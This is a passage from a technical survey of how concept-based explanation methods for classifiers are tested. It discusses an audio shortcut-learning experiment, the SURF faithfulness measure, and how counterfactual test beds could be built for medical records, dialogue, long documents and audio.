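The list also excludes methods that discover concepts by themselves. One can test such a method by planting a cue and giving the method no description of it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this with sound recordings in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained two classifiers to recognise each of five sounds (applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids), one on recordings in which a second sound was always present, such as laughter with applause, and one on recordings without it.

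Their method masks short segments of a recording to find the ones that most affect the classifier's output. It keeps the top tenth of segments and has six audio-language models describe them. Another language model then condenses the descriptions for each class into a few concepts, and a concept counts only if at least three of the six models agree on it.

The researchers first had to find out which classifiers had learned to use the second sound, so they compared recall on test recordings with and without it. Recall here is the average of the shares of target and non-target recordings classified correctly. The last column shows whether the method then identified the sound.

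| Target and second sound | Trained with second sound: tested with it | Tested without it | Trained without it: tested with it | Tested without it | Named by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 | "Speaking" |
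| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 | No |

Bolaños and colleagues conclude that four classifiers learned a shortcut and that the method clearly exposed three of them. The method also correctly reported no clock for the dogs. The birds are a doubtful case because the recordings with wind and those without it are of different birdsong. Even the classifier trained without wind did better on the windy recordings (0.845 against 0.762). Those recordings may contain clearer birdsong, which could account for about half of the apparent reliance on wind.

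The method also reported cues that nobody had planted, such as "crowd noise" and "beep" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. Most of the applause recordings contained crowds, and half contained music, which can sound like a beep when cut off abruptly. The researchers see this as a strength of the method, but they didn't check whether the classifier used the crowd noise, so there is no reference effect to compare with the method's claim. To measure one, someone would have to add and remove crowd noise, much as Janizek and colleagues painted purple dots on pictures of skin after their ranking had pointed to ink.

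### Behaviour and mechanism

Two models can give the same output for every input but compute it in different ways. Their concept effects would all be identical, so none of these test beds could distinguish between them. An effect of zero is also ambiguous, because a hiring model may contain no information about gender, or it may contain two processes that use gender and cancel each other out. Toker and colleagues say that their benchmark does not reveal how language models represent concepts internally.

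The effect on the output is the right measure for an auditor who wants to know how a model treats women, but someone who wants to repair the model, or predict its behaviour on very different inputs, needs to know more about the computation.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, published in 2026, use "faithful" in a sense closer to this second need. They study methods that discover concepts in image classifiers. Such a method provides a set of directions in the network's activations for each class, with an importance for each direction. Kumar and Ahuja argue that if the explanation is faithful, one should be able to recompute the network's scores from it. Their measure, called SURF, does this with the simplest possible formula, the surrogate:

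estimated score for class i = Σₖ αᵢₖ · pᵢₖ(h),

where h stands for the activations before the network's last layer, pᵢₖ(h) is how strongly concept k is present in them, and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance for the class. Suppose a photograph has 2.0 of "striped", with an importance of 1.5 for zebras, and 1.0 of "four-legged", with an importance of 0.5. The estimated zebra score is 3.5. If the network's actual score is 5.0, the error is 1.5.

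SURF averages these errors over all classes. It also converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a number between 0 (identical) and 1.

Some earlier measures used more complicated surrogates, some with a trained neural network inside. Other measures deleted concepts and recorded how much the classifier's performance fell. Kumar and Ahuja object that a complicated surrogate can make up for what the explanation lacks, and that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Removing gender or grammatical number from a language model raises similar problems to deleting a concept.

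They also tested the measures themselves. They started with a perfect explanation, the weights of the network's last layer, and made it progressively worse. The table gives the error in the probabilities, calculated with three measures.

| Explanation | SURF | Measure introduced with ICE | Measure introduced with ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
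| Same directions, random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random directions and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

The measure introduced with ICE, another method for discovering concepts, does not use the importances, so its score is the same when they are random. The ConceptSHAP measure gives a completely random explanation a better score than a perfect one. Testing measures on explanations known to be random or perfect is useful, and would be worth doing for the text benchmarks too.

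Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods, each with five concepts per class, on a network that recognises objects. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to describe activations with a few directions at a time, did best, with an error of 0.195. ConceptSHAP's error was 0.882, almost the same as the random explanation's. Adapted versions of ConceptSHAP, which used concepts chosen by people, also did badly on CEBaB and LIBERTy. ICE picked the same class as the network for 98.9% of the images but had an error of 0.628, so an explanation can reproduce a classifier's decisions without reproducing its probabilities.

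However, SURF is a limited test of mechanism because it covers only the last layer, where the network just computes weighted sums after most of the interesting computation has happened. The perfect explanation in the table consists of the layer's weights, and a person may not be able to name any of them. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that their measure does not assess whether people can understand an explanation, and they leave earlier layers to future research.

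SURF also doesn't change the image. If all the red bars in a test set were horizontal, a surrogate based on "red" could reproduce the scores of a network that only uses orientation. Recolouring the bars would expose the mistake. It would therefore help to combine the two approaches by computing the surrogate's scores for both images of a counterfactual pair and checking whether it predicts the change in the network's output.

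### What a new domain must supply

Building a test bed for another kind of input requires a list of concepts, with their possible values and combinations, and a generator that can produce an input twice, changing one concept while keeping the background noise the same. For total effects, the generator must also include equations for how the concepts influence one another.

The third requirement is a check that only the intended change occurred. LIBERTy's plausibility ratings can miss accidental changes, so having raters list every difference between the two versions would be more informative. Regenerating an input from the same concept values would also show how large an effect must be to be distinguished from noise.

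Medical records come closest to having all this. *SimSUM* (Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester, 2024) contains 10,000 artificial records of visits to a family doctor. A medical expert drew a causal graph with 16 variables, including asthma, smoking, pneumonia, five symptoms and the prescription of antibiotics. GPT-4o wrote a note for each visit from the symptoms and underlying conditions, without access to the diagnosis.

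The researchers made the dataset for extracting information from notes, and it contains no counterfactual pairs. But the equations for four of the symptoms suggest a natural way to produce them. Each possible cause has its own chance of triggering the symptom:

P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − p₀) · Π (1 − pᵢ),

where the product runs over the causes that are present, and p₀ covers causes outside the model. For shortness of breath, p₀ is 0.05, asthma has a probability of 0.9 and pneumonia 0.3. A patient with both conditions is short of breath with a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93.

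One could record a separate random draw for each cause and reuse the draws after removing the pneumonia. A patient who was short of breath would still be short of breath if the asthma or an outside cause had also triggered the symptom. This happens in 97% of cases (0.905 ÷ 0.9335). GPT-4o would then write a second note from the new symptoms. Because GPT-4o is never given the diagnosis, pneumonia could affect the note only through the symptoms, and the direct effect of pneumonia on any model that reads the note would be zero.

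SimSUM also marks every passage that mentions a symptom, which would make accidental changes easier to find. Rabaey and colleagues warn that their records lack the variety of real ones and that each covers a single visit. In a record that covers several weeks, changing a symptom on the first day could change later tests, drugs and symptoms, and the equations would have to include all of these effects.

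LIBERTy's interviews already provide a test bed for dialogue, but they follow a script, so the nurse's answers hardly influence the next question. In a real consultation, a patient who mentions chest pain gets different questions from one who mentions a cough, which makes the doctor's questions mediators. Holding the questions fixed gives a direct effect, but the doctor may then ask about a pain that the patient no longer has in the counterfactual. Measuring a total effect would require recording each speaker's random choices separately, so that the questions can change while the doctor's manner stays the same.

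Long documents make accidental changes more likely. In a fifty-page contract or medical history, one concept can affect many passages. An editor may miss some of them, and a language model that rewrites the whole document has many more chances to change something else by accident. One way to limit these errors would be to record an outline, generate each section from the concepts it needs, and rewrite only the sections whose concepts have changed.

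Poinsot and colleagues recommend starting with a simple experiment and adding one complication at a time. A researcher following this advice could keep LIBERTy's equations and extend the CVs from 300 words to 3,000. If the ranking of the methods changed, the longer texts would be the likely reason.

**Audio** has fewer concept-based methods to test. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that most explanations of audio models still highlight parts of the input, and that researchers have developed concept-based methods mainly for images and, to a lesser extent, text. *ConceptCaps* (2026), which builds a set of concept examples for music, attributes the limited use of TCAV in that field to a shortage of good examples.

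Some audio counterfactuals are easier to make than text ones, because a sound can be added to a recording without changing the sounds already there. Mixing laughter into a recording of applause gives a pair of recordings that differ only in the laughter. Similar pairs with and without wind would have settled whether the classifier in Bolaños and colleagues' experiment relied on wind to recognise birds. A mixed recording may sound slightly wrong, for example if the laughter has the echo of a different room, just as a dog pasted into a photo of a bathroom looks wrong. But many concepts in speech, such as a speaker's age or accent, are not separate sounds. Changing them requires a voice generator, which may also change the speed or mood of the voice.
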